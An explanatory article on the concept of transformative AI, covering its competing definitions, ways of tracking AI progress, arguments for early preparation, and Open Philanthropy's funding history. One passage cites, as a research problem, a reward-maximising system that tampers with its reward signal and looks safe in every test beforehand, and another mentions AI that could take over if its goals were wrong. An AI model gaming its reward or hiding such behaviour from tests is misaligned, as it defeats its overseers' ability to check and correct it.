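# Transformative AI: what the concept means, how it is used in long-run planning, and how funders and governments have tracked it

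## What "transformative AI" means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change civilisation about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Most writers on the subject treat it as something still to come. Charitable funders, forecasters, economists and, lately, governments use the term when they plan for a change of that size or want warning of it. The term dates from 2016, when Holden Karnofsky ran the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving. He was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority and wanted a name for the kind of AI he had in mind. The term caught on, but its meaning has shifted, so two people who agree that transformative AI is ten years off may be expecting quite different things.

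### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough definition and a detailed one. On the rough definition, AI is transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He thought this left a great deal to judgment, so he added a list. On the detailed definition, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

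- The science clause covers AI systems that can do everything human scientists would have to do, with no human help, to develop some other technology, where people eventually come to see that technology as the main driver of a transition on the agricultural or industrial scale.
- The jobs clause covers AI systems that can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or the tasks that earned over 50% of the world's wages.
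- The AI-technology clause covers surveillance, autonomous weapons or any other technology with AI at its core, once it is advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

"Unaided" here describes the systems' level of ability. Karnofsky allowed that human scientists might keep working with such systems, and might achieve more with them than the systems would alone. He included the condition to exclude the AI of 2016. Tying the jobs clause to the jobs of 2016 also keeps its standard fixed, since the meaning of "most jobs" would otherwise change as machines took over old work and people moved into new work.

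Neither definition implies the other. If a company built a machine that could do most of the jobs of 2016 cheaply, and every government immediately banned it, the machine would meet the jobs clause without having changed the world. Karnofsky expected that anything on his list would quite probably satisfy the rough definition too. But the usual summary of his term, that it defines AI by its effects, is only mostly right, because the jobs clause is a test of ability and price.

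Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects because of how Open Philanthropy chose causes. It judged a cause partly by how many people it affects and how deeply, and it was willing to fund work with a low chance of success. He therefore asked whether the most extreme outcome of each cause could compare with the largest events in history. He thought most causes could not produce an outcome that large, but that AI might. He set aside whether a machine is conscious or has emotions, since that makes no difference to the size of its effects. He also believed that AI could cause a change this large in many ways, some of which don't require replicating everything the human brain does. This belief contributed to his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

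Karnofsky compared his term with three others. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word, is an intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every domain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence is AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical worker. A machine that fits any of these definitions would probably satisfy the jobs clause and so count as transformative.

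Transformative AI need not be general. An AI that could only read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments to test them couldn't manage a shop or argue a case in court. It would still be transformative if it sped up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky gave a version of this example. He was less sure about a leap in surveillance, with machines taking over the work of interpreting data. Whether that counted would depend on how it played out.

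The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry, a reference page on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines transformative AI by its effects, unlike AGI and superintelligence, which it defines by their capabilities. Usage doesn't always follow this distinction. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, is close to Karnofsky's jobs clause. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists purely economic definitions of AGI, including one based on $100 billion in profits.

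### How large a change

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. He didn't blame them, because people often talked about a coming "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds like the same idea. In his experience, they meant a much smaller change.

To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, including life expectancy, output per person and the energy available to each person. The changes after the first industrial revolution are so large that the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars and the supposed second and third industrial revolutions all look small in comparison.

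Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a study he published as a personal project, reports that world output per person stayed between about 90 and 200 dollars a year (in 1990 international dollars) from ancient times until 1800. Output per person then reached 300 dollars by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. The study also reports that average life expectancy may have changed by about five years over all the centuries before industry, and that it rose by about 36 years from its pre-industrial peak to 2000.

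Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or social life. He adopted the common view that the industrial revolution caused the later gains, but conceded that this could easily be wrong. More than nine-tenths of the rise in output per person came after 1900, while electricity, the car engine and then the computer were spreading. So the first industrial revolution had a far larger effect than the second and third only if it is credited with everything that grew out of it. That is a reasonable way to treat a turning point, but if the industrial revolution gets credit for gains that took two centuries to arrive, an AI system could be transformative in the same sense long before the gains appear in statistics. Muehlhauser allowed for this in his note, writing that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact within its forecast period, only a decent chance that the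 impact would be more or less locked in by then.

### A weaker sense, and a different one

By 2019 people were using "transformative AI" for changes of very different sizes, some as large as the industrial revolution, some about as large as electricity, and some already under way. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone tried to clarify the term. They treated practically irreversible change as the core of the idea, then asked how broad the change is (how many parts of life it reaches) and how extreme (how large it is for the time it takes). Their first version had two levels, and a later version has three.

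| Level | What it requires | Historical analogue | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons and war | Drone swarms |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life; a broad rise in productivity is a key sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language models as the everyday way of working with machines |
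| Radically transformative | The same breadth, and extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that between them can do most economically relevant tasks |

The levels differ mainly in breadth and extremity, and irreversibility does little to distinguish them. One example they give of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists have been stuck with since the 1870s but which nobody would call a transformation of society.

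Karnofsky's sense corresponds to the bottom row of the table, and the level that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call plain "transformative" is much weaker. Their model for it is electricity, which was central to what is usually called the second industrial revolution, one of the events that look minor on Muehlhauser's charts. AI that did for the twenty-first century what electricity did for the twentieth would meet their definition but not Karnofsky's. They chose a weaker definition because many researchers think radical transformation is centuries away or impossible, and a more modest category gives those researchers something to discuss. As a result, "transformative AI" now has both meanings. METR describes it as societal change comparable to the industrial revolution and cites Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, although they proposed a separate name for change of that size.

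They also left open whether the levels occur in order. Steam power came before the wider industrial transformation, and the domestication of plants came before the agricultural one, so in both cases a single important technology provided some warning. Nuclear weapons changed war but did not directly lead to a broader transformation. If radically transformative AI could appear without an earlier stage comparable to electricity, people who rely on that stage as a warning may respond too late.

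Economists use the term differently. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a September 2025 conference at Stanford where they asked participants to assume that transformative AI exists and work out what follows. They described it using a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "country of geniuses in a data center", by which they mean millions of systems at or beyond the level of the best human minds in virtually all cognitive domains, each working 10 to 100 times faster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) both use the term to mean algorithms that enable unaided machines to do every economically valuable task better than humans.

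These definitions are based on what the machine can do, and they require far more capability than Karnofsky's does. They leave its effect on the world open, which suits economists, who want to assume the technology and study the consequences. But the scientific machine described earlier, which transforms the world but can't run a shop, meets Karnofsky's definition but not these.

### Whether anyone could tell

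Critics complain that the term is vague and that nobody can apply it until the transformation is over. Karnofsky granted much of the vagueness, calling his detailed definition far from precise, and offered it to help people who would have to judge for themselves. The complaint about timing appears in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions for 69 terms by the legal research institute LawAI. The review groups transformative AI with terms that describe societal impact, and warns that such terms may only be usable in retrospect, once systems have spread through the economy, which makes them awkward for regulators.

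Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this point much further in *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They expect that AGI, unlike a nuclear explosion, will not be obvious when it happens and will not have immediate consequences. In their view, whether a machine outperforms people at most valuable work is a fact about the world, because it depends on how firms reorganise and what the law permits. They therefore consider testing for it in a laboratory a category error. For example, they argue that no AI can fill a medical researcher's job, however able it is, because society will not let an AI run large medical experiments on people.

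The complaints are easier to judge against a real system, such as OpenAI's o3, a language model from 2025 that searches the web and uses software tools while it reasons. Stronger models of the same general kind have followed and raise the same questions.

By Karnofsky's rough definition, o3 and its successors have not proved transformative so far, because no transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed them. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts transformative economic impacts in the future. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, which dates from September 2026 but relies here on work from 2025, calls the economic results so far disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. This doesn't settle the matter, because the definition covers AI that "precipitates" such a transition, and a cause can come well before its effects are visible.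 Output figures in 1780 didn't show an industrial revolution either, though steam engines were already in use.

The science and AI-technology clauses share a problem. Both require something to turn out to be the main driver of a historic transition, and only later observers can judge whether it was.

The jobs clause does better. A model that works through a screen cannot harvest a field or plaster a wall, so it is hard to see how it could do the tasks of most of the world's full-time jobs. It is harder to rule out that such a model could meet the half of the clause about wages, since desk work tends to pay more. To settle the question, someone would have to try models on a wide sample of real occupations and compare the cost with that of hiring people. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is hopeless, because nobody will know what AI can do in messy real work until it is in use everywhere. That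 seems too strong. Trials in a few hundred workplaces would leave a good deal unknown, but observers would learn more from them than from laboratory tests, and would learn it years before the whole economy had changed.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include the word "potential" in all three of their levels, which makes a large difference for o3. They had already named language models as a plausible path to the middle level, so o3 arguably qualifies there on potential alone, even though the broad rise in productivity that they treat as a key sign is missing. Because a definition that includes potential can apply to a system before it produces results, a lack of results is hardly evidence that the system doesn't qualify. At the radical level, they look for systems that can do most economically relevant tasks, which raises the same doubts as the jobs clause.

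Full automation, the standard in the two economics papers, is the clearest test of whether AI is transformative. AI fails it if people still do even one valuable task better. It would also fail if machines did 95% of the work, though most people would consider that world transformed.

People also disagree about how to apply terms that refer to capability, such as AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 was AGI, while the business scholar Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged" AGI, meaning superb at some things and poor at others. Other people saw a marginal improvement.

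How much the complaints matter depends on what the term is used for. They are serious for a law, which needs a trigger that officials can recognise at the time, but less so for someone deciding what to fund or prepare for. People forecast recessions and save for them even though economists date them only after they have begun. The complaints do show that early warning requires watching something other than the transformation itself.

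### Inputs, capabilities and effects

Observers can track AI's inputs, capabilities and effects. Inputs are money, researchers, data, chips and above all training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. Capabilities are what systems can do in tests. Effects on the world include changes in employment, productivity and the pace of science, as well as accidents and misuse.

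Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments monitor mainly AI's capabilities and impacts, but also who controls the talent, computing power and data. (Jack Clark was at Anthropic, an AI developer.) They distinguished measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats measurements to show change. For example, a government could repeatedly measure how well models find software flaws and how well they repair them. The results could show that AI was improving faster at attack than at defence while there was still time to act. *The Closing Window* (2026), a more urgent paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also covers all three areas, calling for mandatory reports on hardware stockpiles, AI capabilities and incidents.

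The inputs to training a model change first and are fairly easy to count. Research on "scaling laws", the regular relation between these inputs and a model's performance, lets observers use today's inputs to guess roughly what future models will be able to do. But thresholds based on inputs go out of date. According to LawAI, American export controls in the 1990s defined a high-performance computer by its operations per second, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade because ordinary computers kept overtaking it.

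Capability tests are closer to what matters, but predicting real-world consequences from a test score is difficult. *The Closing Window* concedes that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to convert into a level of risk. Developers also train their models to do well on the tests.

Karnofsky's rough definition is about effects, which come last and may be missed by measurements even then. One chapter in the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce argues that GDP statistics leave out much of what AI changes, including free digital goods and improvements in the quality of services.

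Current measures of AI progress disagree. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes fast-growing inputs and models that quickly reach the top of every existing benchmark, but disappointing economic results. The economic effects may still be coming because firms are slow to adopt AI, as they were with electricity. Or the benchmarks may not test the work that economies run on. These explanations imply very different dates for transformative AI, and more benchmark scores of the same kind will not show which is right.

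## How the concept is used to plan for the long run

Nobody can yet reliably predict when transformative AI will arrive. Planners who use the concept argue that funders and governments should prepare for it anyway, and that some of the most useful preparation has to start many years ahead.

### The argument for early work

The argument has three premises: transformative AI would have a very large effect, it has more than a negligible chance of arriving within the planning period, and work done beforehand could change how it turns out. Planners combine them by multiplying:

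expected value of early work = chance of arrival × chance that the work changes the outcome × value at stake

Because the terms are multiplied, large stakes can make up for a small chance of arrival, but if any term is zero, the product is zero. If the chance of arrival is 10%, early work is worth a tenth of what it would be if arrival were certain, so the stakes have to be ten times as large to compensate.

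In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky explained why his organisation was about to give the subject so much staff time. He expected AI to do good on the whole, but he saw two main ways transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe. Authoritarians or terrorists could misuse the technologies it made possible, or a very capable system could pursue a goal its designers had specified badly. He was moderately confident in his estimate of a 10% chance that transformative AI would be developed within 20 years, and highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He thought the stakes more than justified the staff time, even at 10% odds.

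Karnofsky considered a 20-year horizon urgent for a philanthropist because organisations and research fields grow slowly. If the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible, he would still have worked on the cause, but at a lower priority.

He had the most doubts about the premise about early work. He had long suspected that AI would change so much before it became transformative that earlier technical research would be useless. He changed his mind partly because methods have less time to change if the technology arrives within 20 years, and partly because researchers showed him problems that seemed worth studying whenever it arrived. For example, a system that learns by maximising a reward signal might learn to tamper with the signal instead of doing its task, and might look safe in every test before that. Even if such research came to nothing, it would train people who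 could be useful later. He also wanted institutions to look for signs that particular scenarios were becoming more likely, which trackers now try to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that transformative AI's effect will be sudden, and they have built a rival approach to planning on that doubt. Other critics object to how planners calculate the stakes. Some philosophers count everyone who might live in later ages, but this makes the stakes astronomical only if the risk of human extinction later falls close to zero and stays there. Suppose every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 1% per century, that is 99 centuries' worth, and eliminating this century's risk adds only one more. Karnofsky's 2016 case does not depend on astronomical stakes.

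Researchers who think radical change is centuries away reject the premise about how likely transformative AI is to arrive, but their view has become less common. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites Helen Toner's observation that people with "long timelines" used to see no sign of AGI arriving within 30 years and so thought it too early to prepare. Many people who still have "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

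Other critics doubt that early work helps. Ord called the underlying problem nearsightedness in his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help against it. Someone could spend ten years on a safety method for a kind of AI that nobody builds. Early work can also do harm. Karnofsky worried that publicity about AI risk would lead to exaggerated press coverage and then to premature regulation.

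Someone could also accept every premise and still want to wait for better evidence. Ord replied in 2026 that the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only crude responses will be left. That seems right for projects that take years, but a government that can act within months loses less by waiting.

### From a funder's term to a research field

The political scientist Allan Dafoe took the term into policy research. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) asked readers to imagine that a leading AI laboratory sees a breakthrough coming and that, with a big push, it could have superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. He asked what the laboratory, governments and the public would need to know by then, and what agreements they would need to have made. Dafoe defined the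 problem of AI governance as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI. The announcement of his Stanford talk, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, describes the time limit as an "unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline".

Dafoe quoted Karnofsky's definition and then adopted a weaker one, "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He called changes on the scale of the industrial revolution "revolutionary impacts" and used "transformative" for changes between those and the routine reorganisation of industries. He chose the broader term to join the wider discussion of AI, most of which was not about revolutions, and to encourage researchers to notice small beginnings, since the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. He admitted that it might also distract researchers from the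 largest effects.

Policy researchers were already using "transformative AI" more loosely a year before Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone sorted its meanings into levels. That could matter in court because, as LawAI points out, judges in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning. A statute about "transformative AI" might therefore not cover what specialists intended.

The agenda divides the field into three areas, which Dafoe explained by comparing them to building a city. Research on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics is like studying the competing aims of developers, residents and businesses, and research on ideal governance is like drawing up the master plan. Tracking belongs to the technical area. Dafoe asked for measures of computing power, talent, data, insight and money, and of what AI systems can do, all broken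 down by company and country, since a world total would not show who was ahead.

Dafoe's research group thanks Open Philanthropy as one of its funders in its annual report (GovAI 2018). Ord recalls not knowing what "AI governance" meant when he met Dafoe about ten years ago, and reports that the field now has hundreds of practitioners. This is good evidence that early work can build a field, but it is much harder to show whether the field will change how transformative AI turns out.

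### The most important century, and nearcasting

In 2021 Karnofsky made a bolder case in a series of blog posts called "Most important century". According to Open Philanthropy, he argued that this century could be the most important ever for humanity because advanced AI could dramatically speed up science and technology. *Forecasting transformative AI*, one of the posts, described transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Karnofsky concentrated on what he called PASTA, AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to advance science and technology. His 2016 definition had a similar clause about science, but he had offered it as one route among several.

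The series argued that more was at stake in planning for transformative AI, but it gave little guidance on what to do. Karnofsky acknowledged that many actions that would help under one theory of how AI develops would do harm under another. To address this, Karnofsky (2022), in *AI strategy nearcasting*, proposed that planners base their strategy on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's, for instance soon and through methods that AI companies already use. He adapted the term "nearcasting" from "nowcasting", in which analysts estimate who would win an election held today.

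His own nearcast concerns an imaginary company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build something like PASTA within a year. Magma trains its models largely by rewarding behaviour that people approve of, and it can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months without a rival deploying something similar. Given these details, a planner can ask which safety measures would fit into those months and how likely they are to work.

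Karnofsky thought nearcasting was useful partly because an early arrival of transformative AI would leave the least time to react, so advance thinking would matter most. Planners could also repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their conclusions changed. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. In the Magma scenario, the world has hardly changed when transformative AI appears, which implies a very abrupt transition, and he expected the real one to be slower.

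Nearcasting is weakest if transformative AI arrives late. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and AI may have caused double-digit unemployment. Plans that depend on today's companies and politicians would then be of little use. The order of events matters too. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes one path on which AI sets off an explosion of progress in AI itself while the rest of the world looks much as it does today. On that path, preparing to automate safety research is especially important, and planners can leave most other preparations until later. Nearcasting suits that path well, but it is much less suited to one where AI has already been changing the world for years.

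### How dates change choices

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. A training programme takes ten years, and a project to evaluate dangerous abilities in AI models takes two. Each is valuable only if it is finished before transformative AI arrives. The calculation also needs these assumptions:

- Both projects start today, cost the same and finish on time.
- Each delivers all its value at the end, and that value is the same whenever transformative AI arrives afterwards.
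- Neither project affects the date of arrival.
- The chance of arrival in any year, if it hasn't happened yet, is constant. A 10% chance over ten years then means about 1.05% a year, and a 50% chance means about 6.7% a year.
- The funder cares only about expected value and will not pay for a further project afterwards.

The programme's chance of finishing in time is 90% in the first case and 50% in the second. The evaluation project takes only a fifth as long, so its chances are 0.9 and 0.5 raised to the power of one-fifth, or about 98% and 87%.

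| Chance of arrival within ten years | Programme finishes in time | Evaluation finishes in time | Value of a finished programme at which the choices tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% | 1.09 times a finished evaluation |
| 50% | 50% | 87% | 1.74 times a finished evaluation |

If a finished evaluation is worth 1 and a finished programme is worth 1.5, the programme is the better choice at a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving, with an expected value of 1.35 against 0.98 for the evaluation. At a 50% chance, the evaluation is better, with 0.87 against 0.75. If the finished programme were worth 3, it would be better at both probabilities.

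The result depends on how the risk is spread over the ten years. If the 50% chance all fell after the second year, the evaluation would be certain to finish, and the programme would have to be worth twice as much to match it. If it all fell within the first two years, both projects would have the same chance of finishing, so the more valuable one would be the better choice. The all-or-nothing condition also counts against the programme, which in practice might produce its first useful graduates in year three.

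Ord did a similar calculation for writing a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of coming sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific progress. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time. He thinks governments do too little about an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may neglect slow projects. The summary of a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), lists another mistake, which is choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one that does the most good.

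The least realistic assumption is that a finished project is worth the same at any date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds a term for leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if transformative AI arrived at a particular time. Detailed safety plans based on current techniques are most useful if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027. Backing candidates for junior political office does more good if that happens in 2035 or 2045, because some of them will have risen to higher office by then.

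### Spending now or saving

The same reasoning applies to money. Someone who invests it can spend more later, but transformative AI may arrive first. Ord assumed in 2014 that ordinary investments would grow by a few per cent a year after inflation. Suppose they grow by 3%, money is worthless after arrival, and the yearly chances of arrival are those in the example. Saved money then gains about 1.9% a year in expected value if the ten-year chance is 10%, and loses about 3.9% a year if it is 50%. A funder who thinks arrival within ten years is unlikely should therefore save, and one who thinks it's as likely as not should spend, provided that good projects are as easy to find later as they are now.

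Funders have a reason to save, because later funders will know better what to pay for. Ord thought it plausible that specialised research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. But he also thought that work on growth or on choosing a better direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. He advised building flexible resources first, such as money, skills and supporters, and leaving most specialised research for later. At the time, he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. His 2026 estimates put it closer, which weakens the case for delay.

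Spending on recruitment is another way to save, because it turns money into people who can work later. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do good using evidence and calculation, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that growth continued, it would exceed even a 6.7% yearly chance of transformative AI arriving. It might not continue, because movements can collapse, drift from their aims or run out of people to recruit.

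Forethought argues that researchers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated around 2027, because few other people could help in time. Funders probably have more leverage if it happens around 2035, since organisations need years to use large sums well, and by then funders might also be able to pay for AI systems to do research. If it happens early, funders could get rich from investments in AI companies but would struggle to spend most of the money in time. Forethought calls its paper a rough research note, and its estimates depend on guesses about China's future power and the chance that a handful of people take control. The point about how long it takes to spend money well doesn't depend on those guesses.

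Some planners would also leave difficult questions to the much larger number of people who will work on them later. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this larger effort may never happen. If there is a 50% chance that it will happen and make early work pointless, early work loses only half its expected value.

### AI as normal technology

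In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different basis for planning by treating AI as a technology like electricity. They warn that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They object to utopian and dystopian forecasts because both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species.

Their economic argument is that AI diffuses, or spreads into ordinary use, slowly. Before a new ability affects the labour market, companies have to build products around it, employers have to reorganise work, and both have to deal with regulation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and tells policymakers to promote diffusion and improve resilience. Resilience means that many parts of society can withstand harm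 and adapt to it. The opposite policy is nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the forecasts that planners rely on. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they say policymakers should react quickly to unforeseen effects and not depend on "the false comfort of prediction". They concede that they should have recommended resilience for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones.

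*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply, grants that the view it responds to is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that it matters more whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. It also objects that effects that arrive gradually at first need not resemble those of past technologies. The industrial revolution supports that objection, because it started slowly too. Slow diffusion is therefore a better argument against plans that assume a sudden arrival than against plans that assume a large eventual change.

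A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend each other's work, praises the essay but says its argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes or soon will, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the safety question in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They acknowledge that many readers accept their economic argument but not their views on safety. They answer that the two arguments are separate, and only the one about jobs depends on slow diffusion. The safety argument can't depend on it, because a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital doesn't have to wait for employers to reorganise. They argue that nonproliferation is a brittle way to prevent misuse because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences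 across society.

They also warn that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience will have to resort to extraordinary measures such as nonproliferation, which they consider more onerous and less effective. This is also an argument for early work, but it doesn't require an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive.

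## The funder that coined the term: Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015, the year before Karnofsky published his definition of transformative AI. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The organisation is now called Coefficient Giving and expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Some of that money pays for groups that measure and forecast AI progress, so people who rely on their work have reason to ask where the funder's money comes from and how it formed its view of when transformative AI might arrive.

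### How Karnofsky reached 10%

Karnofsky was sceptical at first. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled coming across the idea of risks from advanced AI in 2007 and wondering why hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried. He guessed that the experts had good reasons and hadn't bothered to argue with outsiders. After getting to know AI researchers, he decided that no academic field had taken responsibility for the question, so he could infer little from the experts' silence.

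By May 2016 Karnofsky had estimated that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was more confident that the chance was at least 1%. In both cases, his confidence was about what he thought a maximally thorough investigation would find. He gave no upper limit, and no date by which he thought transformative AI was more likely than not.

Karnofsky looked first at surveys and trends but gave them little weight. The survey he found most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2014, asked AI researchers by what year they saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within the 20 years he was considering. But he suspected that most of the researchers had answered off the top of their heads. Their dates could be too early, because people who think about such questions may be unusually excited about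 AI, or too late, because people who extrapolate from past progress may overlook how quickly money and people were entering the field.

The most relevant trend Karnofsky could find was in the price of computing, which some writers had used to estimate when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain. It seemed possible that one already had. Karnofsky thought he could infer very little from this about what AI would be able to do, although Open Philanthropy later based a much more elaborate forecast, the biological anchors report, on comparisons with the brain.

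He relied mainly on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were early in their careers and were close friends he had met through effective altruism and GiveWell, a charity evaluator he co-founded. They discussed whether AI would need a separate insight for each kind of thinking, or whether a few general methods might be enough. Deep learning, a general way of fitting very complex models to data, had recently made the second possibility more plausible. In a well-known image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. In March 2016 a program that used deep learning beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five.

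The advisers and three other early-career researchers listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. The list didn't look especially long, many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky concluded that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more advances of similar importance, might be enough for transformative AI. Taken together, the researchers' estimates suggested a probability of 10% or more.

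Some prominent researchers disagreed. Andrew Ng compared working to prevent evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky thought Ng might be right about some kinds of AI, but could find no systematic argument that transformative AI was so far off.

He also named the findings that would have led him to a much lower figure, most importantly a longer and more varied list of open problems or lower odds from his advisers. The others were surveys with a much later 10% date and clear evidence that computers were still decades from matching the brain. He denied that he had chosen 10% merely because he couldn't rule out transformative AI. For comparison, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

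The two most important of these tests were not independent, because the same few people drew up the list and supplied the odds. If they were too optimistic about deep learning, they would probably have made the list too short and the odds too high. Karnofsky discussed his conclusions with other AI researchers and saw few signs that they found them unreasonable, but those conversations were confidential and often short. He admitted that outsiders could not check the discussions behind his estimate, and he did not expect to convince them.

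The 20-year period in Karnofsky's estimate ends in 2036. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, now the organisation's chief executive and president, recall that 10% felt very bold at the time, and think some of their early views now look accurate or even conservative. They point out that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was June 2033 when they wrote. This shows that other forecasters have moved towards Karnofsky's view, but not that he was right. Whether or not transformative AI arrives by 2036, the outcome won't prove "at least 10%" wrong, so his reasoning is easier to judge than his number. His claim that a few general methods could take AI a long way has held up well, since language models built in broadly the same way now write software, prove theorems and draft reports.

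### From early grants to a billion dollars a year

Open Philanthropy had few obvious projects to support in its first years. Its staff did not know, for example, whether stricter regulation would reduce the danger from AI or move its development to countries with lower safety standards. It mostly funded academic research, new institutions and training. *Change agents*, a Forbes India profile of the two donors, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, about a decade ago. In 2017 they gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit through their foundation.

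Some of the small grants went to projects that grew into large programmes. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a summer course that several students were running as a side project. The course became MATS, a training scheme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people.

Totals for the early years are harder to find. Longterm Wiki, an automatically compiled reference site, repeats an estimate from the discussion forum LessWrong that Open Philanthropy spent about $336 million on AI safety from 2017 to 2024, or 12% of its total giving. The funder's own figures show a steep rise in recent years.

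| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Technical AI safety alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | No total yet |

The middle column comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the last from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people. The organisation can seem to have spent either $46 million or $168 million in the same year because some figures have a narrower scope.

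Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical safety research in 2024. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. He also thought the organisation had been slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more productive by letting researchers test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems. If he is right, Open Philanthropy underreacted to fast AI progress even though the 10% estimate was central to its case for working on AI.

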